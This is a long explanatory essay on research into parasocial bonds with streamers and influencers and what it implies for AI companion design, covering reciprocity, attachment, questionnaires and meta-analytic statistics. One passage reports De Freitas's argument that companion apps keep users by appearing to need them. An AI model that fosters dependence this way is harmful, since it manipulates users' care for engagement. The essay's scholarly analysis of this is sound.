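# What research on parasocial relationships with streamers implies for the design of AI companions

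## What parasocial relationships are and how live streaming changed them

A parasocial relationship is a bond with a media figure that continues between viewings and that the figure does not return in kind. The figure may be a newsreader, a singer, a character in a series or someone who plays video games live on the internet. Researchers have studied these bonds since the 1950s, and their work has a new use now that many people hold long-running personal conversations with AI systems. The designers of those systems have to decide how warm, available and insistent to make them, and research on the audiences of human performers is one of the larger bodies of evidence on mostly one-sided bonds.

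### Horton and Wohl's account

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea in a 1956 essay for the journal *Psychiatry*, titled *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*. They drew on observation of radio and television personalities and ran no experiment, as AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out. They were mainly interested in hosts who talk directly to the audience, as if in person. The more such a host adjusts the show to the response viewers presumably give, the more viewers tend to give that response. Horton and Wohl called the result a "simulacrum of conversational give and take". They also stressed that the persona, their word for the performer as the audience knows them, is "a regular and dependable event" in the viewer's life (quoted in Every's *The Blurred Lines of Parasocial Relationships*).

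The same essay describes the interaction as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". *Parasoziale Interaktion* (Hippel, 2003), a German review of how later researchers read the essay, explains that this control leaves viewers free to choose among the relationships on offer and to withdraw whenever they like, but not to start a new relationship or change an existing one. It adds that the performer has no information about how viewers react and has to rely on assumptions. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, attributes the one-sidedness to the channel, which carries the performer's actions to the viewer but does not carry the viewer's reactions back. Reciprocity therefore "can only be suggested", however skilled the host, as Horton and Wohl write in a passage reproduced in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, 'stans',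 and 'try guys'*.

In Hippel's reading, Horton and Wohl saw parasocial bonds as an ordinary product of the medium, not a disorder, and usually as a supplement to relationships with other people. Some viewers do replace human company with a performer, but the essay treats them as extreme cases. Hippel complains that later researchers, especially those who explain media use by the needs it satisfies, defined parasocial contact by these extreme cases and so came to see it as an inferior substitute. This overlooks what viewers gain from a one-sided relationship. They have little responsibility for it, can leave without offending anybody, and do not have to present themselves to the other party. A person talking to an AI system is still free to leave but loses some of the last advantage, since there is no conversation until they write something, and what they write is often about themselves.

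Hippel also finds an ambiguity in the essay that nobody has fully resolved. Horton and Wohl say in one place that viewers experience parasocial relationships in the same way as actual ones, but elsewhere they strictly distinguish the two by whether the relationship is mutual. These positions are compatible if the first is about how a relationship feels and the second is about how it works. This distinction is useful when the other party is a machine that replies.

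### Interaction and relationship

For decades researchers used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" interchangeably, which, according to *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming* (2021), confused the understanding of both concepts. Parasocial interaction is a viewer's feeling, while watching, that a performer is engaging with them personally. A parasocial relationship continues after the programme ends. AURA Lab gives the example of a devoted viewer of the evening news who talks back to the screen while the anchor is on, which is parasocial interaction, and misses the anchor on vacation days, which requires a parasocial relationship.

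Questionnaires now measure parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships separately. Hartmann and Goldhoorn developed the Experience of Parasocial Interaction Scale, which has six items rated from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 7 ("totally agree"). *Video-based cognitive-behavioral intervention for COVID-19 anxiety*, a trial in which participants filled in the scale after watching therapeutic clips, gives a sample item. Viewers rate how far they felt, while watching, that the performer "knew I paid attention to him/her". A performer in a recorded clip can't know who is watching, so the scale measures the strength of an illusion.

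PRISM is a 22-item survey about people's relationships with online celebrities. Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow (2024), in *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, tested it on 606 adults, each of whom named one favourite. Three quarters followed that person mainly on YouTube and 18% on Twitch, the live-streaming platform. One item reads "[NAME] makes me feel as if I am with a friend"; others concern caring what happens to the celebrity, seeking out information about them and sharing their opinions. People who watched more often scored somewhat higher on three of the survey's four parts (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.30). The year they started following made no difference, which suggests that this kind of bond does not need years to form.

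Boyd and colleagues also found that the survey works the same way for YouTube, where most videos are recordings, as for Twitch, which allows fair comparisons between the platforms. However, none of the 22 items concerns whether the celebrity has ever replied. The nearest is "[NAME] understands the kinds of content I want to see", which touches on perceived responsiveness, the sense that the other party understands, values and cares for you. A researcher who used PRISM alone could therefore measure the strength of a viewer's bond with a streamer, but not how much the streamer's replies contributed to it.

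The distinction between parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships also largely held in a study of everyday viewing. In *Exploring Everyday Media Use*, Möri, Wirz and Fahr (2025) tracked the Netflix viewing of 94 people for two weeks and surveyed them before and after each session. When participants watched to escape daily life or to have something to discuss with others, they engaged more closely with a character during that session, but their sense of friendship with the character was no stronger. Doing something else while watching, such as cooking, was associated with weaker engagement but not with a different relationship score. Only how intensely people felt they had watched was associated with higher scores on both. The study's measure of interaction was broader than the feeling of being personally engaged and closer to how much the viewer thinks about a character. Characters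 in a series also rarely address viewers. Still, the results suggest that a change in engagement during one session need not change the lasting bond, so a one-session experiment with a chatbot is probably a poor guide to that bond.

Older findings require some care because the two most popular questionnaires, used in over 100 publications between them, predate the distinction between parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships. Boyd and colleagues report that some scholars consider the questionnaires mislabelled because they have "interaction" in their names but mostly measure relationships.

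### Streamers, VTubers and influencers

An influencer is someone with a large social media following who posts videos, pictures or text, often including paid promotion. Followers can comment, and the influencer may answer some comments hours or days later. A streamer broadcasts live, typically for several hours at a time, while playing a game, drawing or just talking. The largest live streaming platform is Twitch, which had tens of millions of daily users in 2021, according to the University of Florida's *More is Not Necessarily Merrier*. The article calls Twitch "masspersonal", meaning that it combines a mass audience with personal messages.

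The live chat is the personal part of a stream. Any viewer with an account can type a message beside the video, and everyone watching sees it almost at once, including the streamer, who usually keeps the chat open on a second screen. The streamer may read a message aloud and respond to it for the whole audience to hear. New messages push old ones out of sight. Streamers also thank people who donate, so a viewer can pay to improve the odds of being noticed.

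A VTuber is a streamer who appears as an animated avatar, voiced and controlled by a human performer who is usually hidden from the audience. In Japanese this performer is called the *nakanohito*, "the person inside". *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (2026) describes performer and character as so closely intertwined that when the performer leaves, the agency retires the character too. In interviews for *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* (2025), viewers felt more distant from VTubers because of the avatar, and a small number preferred this distance, although earlier research on virtual influencers suggests a somewhat different effect. VTubers are a useful comparison for AI companions because they have a person behind an artificial face, while a companion can have a thoroughly human manner with no person behind it.

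Live chat undermines the reason Horton and Wohl gave for calling the relationship one-sided, since the viewer's reaction now can get back to the performer. Daniel and Kowert (2021), in *The one-and-a-half sided parasocial relationship*, proposed the name in their title for this in-between condition. They list six features of the bond between viewers and streamers:

- the potential for reciprocal communication
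- strong community affiliation, meaning that viewers feel they belong with the other viewers
- fandom cultures
- wishful identification, which is the wish to be like the streamer
- high emotional engagement
- increased presence, the impression of being there together

Only the first of these features involves replies, and Daniel and Kowert describe it as a potential. Most viewers will not get a reply most of the time. A private conversation with an AI system takes this feature much further than any streamer could, but it leaves out community and fandom, which depend on other viewers.

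The size of the "half" depends on how many people are watching. *A Systematic Review of Literature on User Behavior in Video Game Live Streaming* notes that the exchange can run both ways, but that the one-way form predominates above a certain number of viewers. IC4ML, a media-literacy site, doubts that anyone in a chat with thousands of participants feels seen, but observes that people keep sending messages anyway. A streamer with a dozen viewers can hold something close to an ordinary group conversation.

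### Three kinds of reciprocity

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. The user writes or speaks, and a language model generates a reply based on the message and the conversation so far. Many users give their companion a name and a lasting role in their lives. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of companion users and their well-being, participants chose their companion's role from a list that included acquaintance, friend, sibling, romantic partner, spouse, therapist and mentor. Even a devoted viewer could imagine a television host in few of these roles, because a therapist or mentor has to respond to what the other person tells them.

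Broadcasting, streaming and AI companions differ in how much reciprocity people get when they send a message. Reciprocity is absent in broadcasting, limited in streaming and simulated in AI companions, whose replies fit what the user said but come from a system not known to have any feelings or stake in the relationship. Some researchers prefer to call the resulting bond an attachment, the kind of tie people form with those they turn to for safety.

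Suppose that a viewer called Ines has failed her driving test for the second time and writes the same two sentences about it in three places. The first is an email to the host of a late-evening television show, which his assistant may open and answer with a standard thank-you. That night the host looks into the camera and says how good it is to have her company. Ines may well feel that he means her, but he says this to everyone every night, and nothing he says depends on whether she wrote.

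She then types the sentences into the chat of a streamer with 5,000 viewers. If one viewer in ten writes a line each minute, hers is one of 500. If the streamer answers five of them, more or less at random, her chance of a reply is one in a hundred. If she wrote a line every minute for two hours, she could expect about one reply. That reply would come from a person who had read her words and passed over hundreds of others, and thousands of people would hear it. Even if the streamer never replies, another viewer may type that they failed three times themselves.

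Last, she writes to a companion app. The app replies within seconds, mentioning the driving test, saying that failing twice is common and asking which part went wrong. It would also have replied at four in the morning, and to her next forty messages. No other user sees the exchange, and nobody had to pass over another person's message to answer hers. The app's reply fit what she said better than the host's did and, in all likelihood, better than the streamer's. It is much less clear whether it gave her the same thing as the streamer's one reply in a hundred, because part of the value of being picked out may be that the other person could have picked someone else.

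### Emotional reliance and problematic use

The phrase "unhealthy reliance", common in warnings about AI companions, conflates emotional reliance with problematic use. Emotional reliance means regularly turning to a person or system for comfort or reassurance. It is not harmful in itself, and most people rely on a partner, parent or friend in this way. Use is problematic when a person loses control over it, neglects other parts of life, or continues despite harm.

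Ines relies on the app emotionally if she talks to it for twenty minutes most evenings because it calms her down. Her use is problematic if she regularly stops at three when she meant to stop at midnight, is late for work as a result, and carries on after a warning from her employer. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone may lose whole nights to role-play with a chatbot for the excitement but never turn to it for comfort. Reliance becomes unhealthy, in a sense researchers could test, when it comes with at least one sign of problematic use. Long hours or a strong bond alone are not enough to make it unhealthy, and a person can score high on a survey such as PRISM while their life is in good order.

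Loneliness scores alone can miss displacement, the loss of time or effort for human contact because it goes to an AI or a media figure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study that followed people over time, included a loneliness questionnaire with statements such as "There is no one I can turn to" and "I can find companionship when I want it". Someone with a companion app could truthfully agree with the second statement because of the app, and would then score as less lonely without having seen anyone. Participants also reported how many relatives and friends they had seen or heard from since the previous week, from none to nine or more. A fall in that number could reveal displacement even in a person whose loneliness score was improving. Finding out whether that person had tried and failed to cut down on using the app would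 take a separate question about control.

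## Whether a bond with an AI that answers is parasocial

Findings about streamers and television hosts can guide the design of AI companions only if the two kinds of bond are alike in the relevant respects. Many people already assume that they are. Banks (2026) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that covers bonds with celebrities, fictional characters and artificial intelligence. Researchers at Singapore Management University used "parasocial relationships" in the title of a systematic review of AI companionship. Banks and some companion users think the word is wrong for a system that replies, and other researchers prefer to call the bond attachment.

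### The case for the label

In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) argue from earlier literature, not new data, that a conversation with a chatbot is two lines of one-way communication. It looks two-way because the chatbot takes turns, paraphrases and asks follow-up questions, but in their view the chatbot cannot grasp the context the user believes it shares. The user fills the gaps, reads predicted words as a response from someone, and gradually gives the chatbot a personality and a role. This role suggests a matching one for the user, such as patient to the chatbot's therapist, and trust grows as the two roles become established. Users need not be deluded to respond this way, since politeness or playfulness is enough.

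Designers encourage the process by having the chatbot call itself "I", apologise, wish the user well and express enthusiasm. Maeda and Quan-Haase point out that the chatbot stays friendly even when the user is rude, and conclude that its kindness is a built-in service, not an investment in the user. They suggest that chatbots are more like fictional characters, who have no stakes or responsibilities, than celebrities, who earn money from fans by meeting their expectations. This matters most when someone confides suicidal thoughts and expects responsible treatment from a system that cannot take responsibility.

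On this view, an AI companion is in one respect more one-sided than a streamer, although it replies far more often. A streamer who ignores a regular viewer for a month may lose a subscriber, while the companion itself loses nothing. The company behind it can lose revenue, because companion apps typically earn money from continued use. The company also designs how the companion behaves and can change this overnight. Horton and Wohl's condition that the performer controls the relationship therefore fits the company better than the companion.

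It is harder now than in 2024 to defend the claim that language models cannot follow context, but the point about stakes does not depend on that claim.

### The case against the label

Banks defines reciprocity as exchange in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's. The parties need not be human, have intentions or contribute equally. Banks finds that companions meet none of Horton and Wohl's conditions. Neither the user nor the system controls the conversation alone. The user exchanges real messages rather than imagining a part in somebody else's story. Many systems adapt to the user over time. Users also put in effort, and some feel responsible for keeping their companion going, whereas a television viewer has no obligation to the host.

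Banks expects the objection that the relationship is too unequal to be reciprocal, and replies that relationships between parents and children are unequal too. People project feelings onto their dogs and don't usually call those bonds parasocial, so the possible objection that users merely project feelings onto the machine doesn't show that their bond with it is parasocial.

globythemeatwad, a writer in the companion community, makes a similar argument from the user's side in *You're Using Parasocial Wrong*. The essay complains that academic surveys with "parasocial" in the title keep appearing in companion forums, and argues that long, personal and recurring conversations contradict the definition. On this account, an AI that performed as a streamer or pop musician would be a parasocial figure, because its fans would know far more about it than it knew about them. One reader commented that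 they had adopted the word because they and their companions had unequal status and they believed at the time that the companions had no experience or understanding. That is close to Maeda and Quan-Haase's reason, so users seem to be divided along the same lines as researchers.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much reciprocity requires. Both accept that the replies depend on what the user writes and that users need not be deluded about the machine. Banks calls the definition minimal, and even a chess program would meet it, since its moves depend on its opponent's. The definition is enough to distinguish a companion user from a television viewer, but not to show that a companion's reply is worth as much to the user as a person's. A relationship can be called one-sided because the other party does not answer or because the other party has nothing invested. AI companions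 do answer, so a bond with one can be one-sided only in the second sense.

Research on close human relationships also gives a mixed answer. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compared conversations with chatbots to the definition of a close relationship and found some of its features, including mutual influence, frequent and varied conversation, and responses that people perceive as supportive. Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 users of Replika, a companion app. Closeness developed in stages, much as it does between people, and largely through confiding. But the relationships were often asymmetrical, and users benefited emotionally without expecting reciprocity. The researchers call such relationships hybrid. Twelve users of one app cannot represent companion users in general, but their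 accounts suggest that a person can stop expecting reciprocity and still keep the bond.

### De Freitas's attachment account

Attachment theory began as an account of why infants seek out their caregivers when frightened, and psychologists later extended it to adult partners, pets and objects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that the theory also applies to AI companions because their users show all four established markers of attachment.

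Proximity maintenance is a lasting desire to stay close to the other party. In one interview study, 14 Replika users talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while working or made it part of their bedtime routine. These habits are weak evidence of such a desire, since people also keep a radio on while they work. Ratings of closeness are stronger evidence. Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

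Separation distress is sadness or longing when contact ends, and here De Freitas cites mourning among Replika users after an update changed their companions.

A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort in distress. Experiments found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. But De Freitas reports a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion daily. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped.

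A secure base gives a person the confidence to do things elsewhere. Ines's app has worked as a secure base if she talks to it about the failed driving test and then books a third attempt, but only as a safe haven if it calms her every evening and she never books. De Freitas considers this the least supported of the four markers. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without the app, and 18% of teenagers in a survey of 1,060 had used companions to practise social interactions. Other studies suggest that companions replace human contact or weaken social skills. He describes the evidence as tentative because the studies rarely compare companions with other kinds of support. The lack of firm evidence matters for design because the secure base most clearly distinguishes a bond that helps someone live their life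 from one that only soothes them.

De Freitas also compares AI companions with other objects of attachment on seven features: whether they respond to the person, seem to understand emotions, are available on demand, seem to have an inner life, affirm the person's feelings, refrain from judging, and make the person want to look after them. Celebrities have only an apparent inner life. Pets have every feature except seeming to understand emotions and affirming feelings. Humans can have five of the seven, but they are not always available and they do judge. AI companions have all seven, which is why De Freitas calls them "hyper" attachment objects. Making people want to look after them also supports his separate argument that apps keep users by appearing to need them.

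De Freitas's comparison consists of judgements about typical cases rather than measurements, and it allows that a feature may be only partly present. Streamers fit the celebrity column poorly because they answer some viewers, keep a regular schedule and may affirm what a viewer says. They would probably have several of the features in part. None of the seven features concerns whether the other party has a stake in the relationship, so De Freitas could be right about all of them without refuting Maeda and Quan-Haase.

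Calling the bond an attachment also does not rule out calling it parasocial. De Freitas himself treats bonds with celebrities as attachments without a mutual relationship, and *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theory paper from China, defines attachment to AI as a one-way bond.

### Impram and Szabo's review

A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied the same four markers in a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, and was more sceptical. The team found that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Impram wanted to examine what researchers had measured before accepting words such as "attachment" and "dependence". One of the 12 studies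 was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Such support might indicate a safe haven, but it is little evidence for the other three markers.

The review covered work from 2010 to 2025, but the records of the original database search did not survive. The team later checked each source against published records, dropped two, and added one they had missed. The resulting set is not exhaustive, and two of the 12 studies were preprints. Failing to demonstrate attachment in such a small set of studies does not show that attachment is absent.

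De Freitas and the reviewers can both be right, because they apply different standards to the evidence. De Freitas looks for each of the four markers anywhere in the literature and finds them in largely different groups of people, such as closeness in Replika users and the secure base in students. He cites no study in which the same users showed all four. If the same users must show all four, attachment-like behaviour is well documented but full attachment is still unproven. The problem predates companion apps. Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* reviewed 30 studies of bonds with robots and, according to Dolan, found that such work rarely builds on established attachment theory.

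Attachment and addiction are also easy to confuse, because the same reaction can count as a sign of either. Suppose that Ines's app is down for an evening and she feels miserable. An attachment researcher could call this separation distress, while an addiction researcher could call it withdrawal. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes users who feel incomplete when they cannot reach an AI system, which some researchers interpret as an emotional bond. One miserable evening does not amount to problematic use, and *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) likewise requires more than this to use the word "dependence". If a different chatbot would have cheered Ines up, she probably missed the activity more than the companion.

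### What parasocial questionnaires measure when the AI replies

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave questionnaires that included parasocial measures to 303 users of AI companions. They found that parasocial experience was among the factors most strongly associated with the companions' psychological impact. They note that AI agents differ from media figures because they can "talk back". Yet one of the definitions behind their measures describes parasocial relationships as one-sided, and another describes the experience of parasocial interaction as a sense of mutual awareness.

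Mutual awareness means something different when the other party replies. Hartmann and Goldhoorn ask viewers whether the performer knew of their attention, and a high score for a television host reflects an illusion. A user who gives her companion app a 7, the top score, may only mean that it answered what she wrote, which is true. Another user might give it a 1 because she is sure that software knows nothing, and still talk to it every night. The score then depends on the user's opinion about machine minds as well as the strength of her bond. *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* (Liu, 2025) reviewed research in this area and found a tendency to misconstrue parasocial interaction as reciprocity and sociability.

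In Hwang and colleagues' follow-up, 110 of the participants talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot that the researchers had built. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge with their perceptions of their own companions. Bonds may form very quickly, or the questionnaires may partly measure how a person responds to chatbots in general. If the second explanation is right, the scores are a poor guide to any particular relationship.

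Better questionnaires would have separate items for whether the replies fit, whether the user felt understood, and whether the user believes that anything is aware of them. Researchers would also need to check that an item works the same way for streamers and for AI, as Boyd and colleagues did for YouTube and Twitch. Without that check, a higher score for companions than for streamers does not show a stronger bond.

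### What each position predicts

If Maeda and Quan-Haase are right, findings about media figures should apply fairly directly to AI companions, because people's own projection largely creates the bond in both cases. Human-like cues such as a name, a face and the word "I" should strengthen the bond even when they don't make the replies more useful. Studies in which those cues made little difference would be evidence against this view.

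De Freitas's attachment account gives streamer research a smaller role. In attachment theory, people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious and seek more reassurance. Designers who made a companion reply only occasionally, as a busy streamer does, could therefore unintentionally make users more preoccupied with it. Evidence that occasional replies are harmless or protective would somewhat weaken this account.

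Banks considers the structure of the conversation most important, so small streams should be a better guide to AI companions than large ones. A viewer who chats with a streamer in front of a dozen people should resemble a companion user more than a viewer in an audience of 5,000 does. Research on how people set boundaries and repair trust should also be more useful than research on television audiences.

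If Impram and Szabo are right, no single body of research will apply in full to AI companions. Strong bonds would often occur without problematic use, and results from scripted chatbots or robots may not hold for systems built on language models. Designers would have to test each lesson on the kind of system they are building, and measure loss of control separately from closeness.

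## How the strength of a bond relates to well-being and compulsive use

A number of surveys have measured followers' bonds with influencers alongside their well-being or their compulsive use of social media. These surveys allow a partial test of whether strong bonds usually come with loss of control. If they did, designers could use attachment as a simple warning sign, measuring it in each user and making the companion less engaging once the score passed some limit.

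Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, pooled 52 correlations between a measure of parasocial interaction or relationship and an outcome related to mental health, taken from 17 studies published between 2018 and 2025. They analysed good outcomes, such as life satisfaction, separately from bad ones, such as addiction to YouTube. Followers with stronger bonds tended to score higher on both, with an average correlation of 0.38 for good outcomes and 0.24 for bad ones.

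| Outcome | Correlations pooled | Average r | 95% confidence interval | r squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 21 | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.63 | 18% |
| Positive functioning, such as self-esteem | 8 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 6% |
| Problematic social media use | 8 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 11% |
| Psychological distress | 15 | 0.17 | −0.11 to 0.43 | 3% |

A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1. If r is 0, the strength of someone's bond does not help predict their score for well-being or problematic use, at least not along a straight line. If r is 1, it predicts that score perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation between people in one score that is associated with variation in the other. For problematic use that share is 11%, and the remaining 89% is associated with other factors, including measurement error.

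Suppose a platform ranks 1,000 followers by the strength of their bond and again by problematic use, and splits each ranking in half. If the two were unrelated, about 250 of the 500 followers with stronger bonds would be in the upper half for problematic use. With a correlation of 0.33 and normally distributed scores, about 304 would be. The other 196 would be in the lower half for problematic use despite their stronger bonds, and another 196 followers with weaker bonds would be in the upper half. A platform that used bond strength to predict which half a follower is in would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most followers in the upper half would not have a serious problem.

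Li and colleagues call parasocial engagement "a psychological double-edged sword". The pooled results can't show that the same person experiences both the benefits and the harms, as the phrase suggests, because the good and bad outcomes come largely from different studies. Only five of the 17 studies contributed to both averages. Of those five, only Wang and Shang's survey of 379 TikTok users in China asked the same people about both life satisfaction and addiction. Bonds may also be associated with both good and bad outcomes because nearly all the scores come from questionnaires, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given.

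### What a new study would probably find

The confidence interval for negative outcomes, 0.08 to 0.38, describes the uncertainty about the average correlation across studies. A designer needs a prediction interval, which gives the range where the correlation in a new group of users is likely to fall. This interval is usually much wider because individual studies can lie far from the average.

The figures that Li and colleagues report are enough to work it out. Correlations are awkward to average directly, so statisticians convert them to a scale called Fisher's z, on which their errors are roughly symmetrical. On this scale the average for negative outcomes is 0.245, with a standard error of 0.093. The true values vary between studies (a variance of 0.069) and also between outcomes within the same study (0.012). Adding these variances to the square of the standard error, taking the square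 root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the distance from the average to each end of the range:

0.245 ± 1.96 × √(0.069 + 0.012 + 0.093²) = 0.245 ± 0.587

The range is therefore −0.34 to 0.83, or about −0.33 to 0.68 when converted back to ordinary correlations. Because the average comes from only ten studies, the real range may be wider.

At the top of this range, bond strength would account for nearly half of the variation in people's problems, and a designer would be wrong to ignore it. At the bottom, more attached followers would have fewer problems than less attached ones. If the true values follow a bell curve, about one in five would be below zero. The same calculation for good outcomes gives a range of about −0.36 to 0.83, so bond strength is no more consistently linked to benefits than to harms.

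Some of this spread arises because "negative outcomes" covers addiction, envy and several attitudes to depression. The range for problematic use alone may be narrower. Even so, the average for influencers is a poor guide to outcomes on any particular platform, and it is even less reliable for a chatbot.

### Why the subgroup results are not levels of risk

Li and colleagues also compared kinds of bond. The average correlation with outcomes, good and bad combined, was 0.56 for parasocial interaction and 0.22 for parasocial relationships. A strong correlation with happiness raises these figures just as much as a strong correlation with addiction does. The higher figure for interaction is therefore not in itself evidence that AI companions, which engage with the user personally in every reply, are harmful.

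The two groups of studies also measured different outcomes. Five of the seven studies of parasocial interaction measured well-being as their only mental health outcome. One of them, *Fear of missing out, social media influencers* (Bartosiak, Lee and Loibl, 2025), surveyed 863 American adults about their social, psychological and financial well-being. All five studies of problematic use measured parasocial relationships, so the figure of 0.56 for parasocial interaction includes no evidence about compulsive use. The labels are also questionable, because a study of perceived friendship with virtual influencers was counted as a study of interaction, though friendship sounds like a relationship.

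The result for adolescents has a similar weakness. Their average correlation was 0.44, against 0.16 for young adults and 0.15 for older ones, but it rests on three correlations. These appear to come from a single survey of 800 Spanish minors, reported in *Smartphone Ownership, Minors’ Well-being, and Parental Mediation Strategies* (Martín-Cárdaba, Martínez Díaz and colleagues, 2024). All three concern bad outcomes, whereas the averages for adults mix bad outcomes with good ones. The comparison is therefore not evidence that adolescents are at greater risk, though they may well be.

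The weak result for distress is not reassuring either, because its confidence interval reaches 0.43 and many of the outcomes in this group are not distress in the ordinary sense. For example, one study looked at bonds with the actor Robin Williams before his death and included a measure of stereotypes about depression, which people can hold without being distressed.

Only two of the 17 studies concern streamers. One examined how viewers think about the risk of depression after a streamer talks about mental health, and the other, by Wolff and Shen, measured well-being among Twitch viewers. Li and colleagues list three more as studies of virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. Those three also measured well-being. Another three studies concern ordinary celebrities. The streamer and virtual influencer studies are the closest to AI companions,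 because streamers can reply and virtual influencers have artificial faces. None of these five studies measured problematic or compulsive use, so they provide no evidence on whether a strong bond is associated with loss of control.

### A survey of problematic engagement

One of the five studies of problematic use, *Followers' problematic engagement with influencers on social media* (Farivar, Wang and Turel, 2022), combined a survey of 500 Instagram users with a Delphi study, which gathers a panel's judgements over several rounds. In *The dark side of social media influencing*, an article for general readers, Farivar, Wang and Turel describe the signs of problematic engagement as always checking influencers' posts, spending too much time on them, and feeling disconnected or lost when unable to check.

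The survey measured followers' attachment to the influencer (the parasocial relationship) and to the influencer's community (a sense of belonging). Followers who were more strongly attached to either reported more problematic engagement. An influencer's social attractiveness was more strongly associated with these attachments than physical attractiveness or the other factors in the survey were.

Farivar and colleagues also found that belonging was less strongly associated with problematic engagement among people who followed more influencers, but the association with the parasocial relationship was no weaker. Perhaps each community matters less to someone who belongs to many, while a favourite influencer matters just as much. If the same were true of AI companions, offering users many characters would not make a strong bond with one of them any safer.

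Farivar and colleagues advise followers to set daily time limits and turn off notifications, and suggest that influencers talk openly about the problem. This advice is sensible, but a survey of this kind cannot test whether it works.

How researchers define problematic engagement can also produce part of the association. Farivar, Wang and Turel's later paper, *Do You See Harm in Your Social Media Influencer Engagement?*, analysed 230 responses and divided problematic engagement into obsession and emotional attachment. The obsession questions covered whether thoughts about checking influencers' accounts intruded into daily activities, and the emotional attachment questions covered whether people felt an urge to check the accounts when lonely or anxious. Both sets of questions came from a scale about the temptation to drink.

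Wanting an influencer's company when lonely is closer to emotional reliance than to loss of control. If it makes up half of a measure of problematic engagement, people with strong bonds will score high almost by definition. The results give a reason to measure the two separately. Obsession and emotional attachment were strongly correlated (0.70), but when the analysis included both, only obsession predicted whether people thought their engagement was harming them. Asking companion users only whether they turn to the app when lonely would miss this difference.

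However, people's perception of harm is an imperfect measure of actual harm. Farivar and colleagues found that obsession was less strongly associated with perceived harm among people whose influencers shared more of their private lives. These followers may have been harmed less, or may have been slower to notice the harm.

### Which way the influence runs

Farivar and colleagues' model treats the bond as a cause of problematic engagement. Nappa, Pabian and colleagues (2026) reversed this order in *Factors Associated With Connectedness to Social Media Influencers*. They surveyed 554 students in Italy and the Netherlands and used problematic social media use to predict four aspects of the bond with a favourite influencer: escape from one's problems, imitation, relating the influencer's life to one's own, and the wish to meet or become like the influencer. Students whose problematic use was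 one standard deviation higher scored 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations higher on each aspect, with other factors held constant.

A cross-sectional survey questions each person once, so it can show that feeling close to an influencer and watching too much go together, but not which causes the other. The researchers choose which one to treat as the cause.

A third factor may also drive both the strength of a bond and compulsive use. Bartosiak and colleagues note that earlier researchers consistently linked fear of missing out to social media addiction, and argue that it also strengthens parasocial interaction, since people with this fear spend more time where influencers post. A follower's bond and compulsive checking could then rise together without either causing the other. Similarly, Dolan (2021) describes a longitudinal study which found that parasocial bonds in the United States grew stronger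 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers who surveyed people only once during that period might have found strong bonds alongside low spirits and blamed the bonds, when the pandemic could have caused both.

Fourteen of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis are cross-sectional surveys. Two more, including the one by Farivar and colleagues, combine such a survey with another method. The last, an experiment on Instagram posts about food, did not assign people to stronger or weaker bonds. Breves and van Berlo (2025), in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships*, consider the field's reliance on one-off surveys and experiments a general limitation. They are developing a method that exposes people to a media figure repeatedly and measures the bond each time.

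An experiment outside the meta-analysis, *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?* (Stein, Liebers and Faiss, 2022), comes closer to testing the effect of a bond. The researchers randomly assigned people to write about a favourite media figure, write about a close friend or relative, or solve puzzles. The 151 participants in the analysis rated their loneliness, mood and social self-esteem on five-point scales before and after. Negative mood fell by 0.19 points among those who wrote about a media figure and by 0.21 among those who wrote about a friend or relative, but by only 0.07 among the puzzle solvers. Loneliness fell by 0.24 points among those who wrote about a friend or relative, and hardly at all in the other two groups.

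Thinking about a media figure can briefly lift a person's mood, although the difference from the puzzles was only just statistically significant. People with stronger bonds did not improve more in mood or loneliness, but their social self-esteem (how they felt about the impression they make on others) rose more. The analysis of bond strength covered only about 40 people, too few to detect a modest effect, and nobody in the experiment watched or talked to the figure they had in mind.

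### What bond strength can predict

On this evidence, followers with stronger bonds will probably report, on average, somewhat more problematic use and somewhat higher well-being than followers with weaker bonds. Bond strength is of little use for identifying which individuals have lost control of their use, so designers would still have to ask users about control directly.

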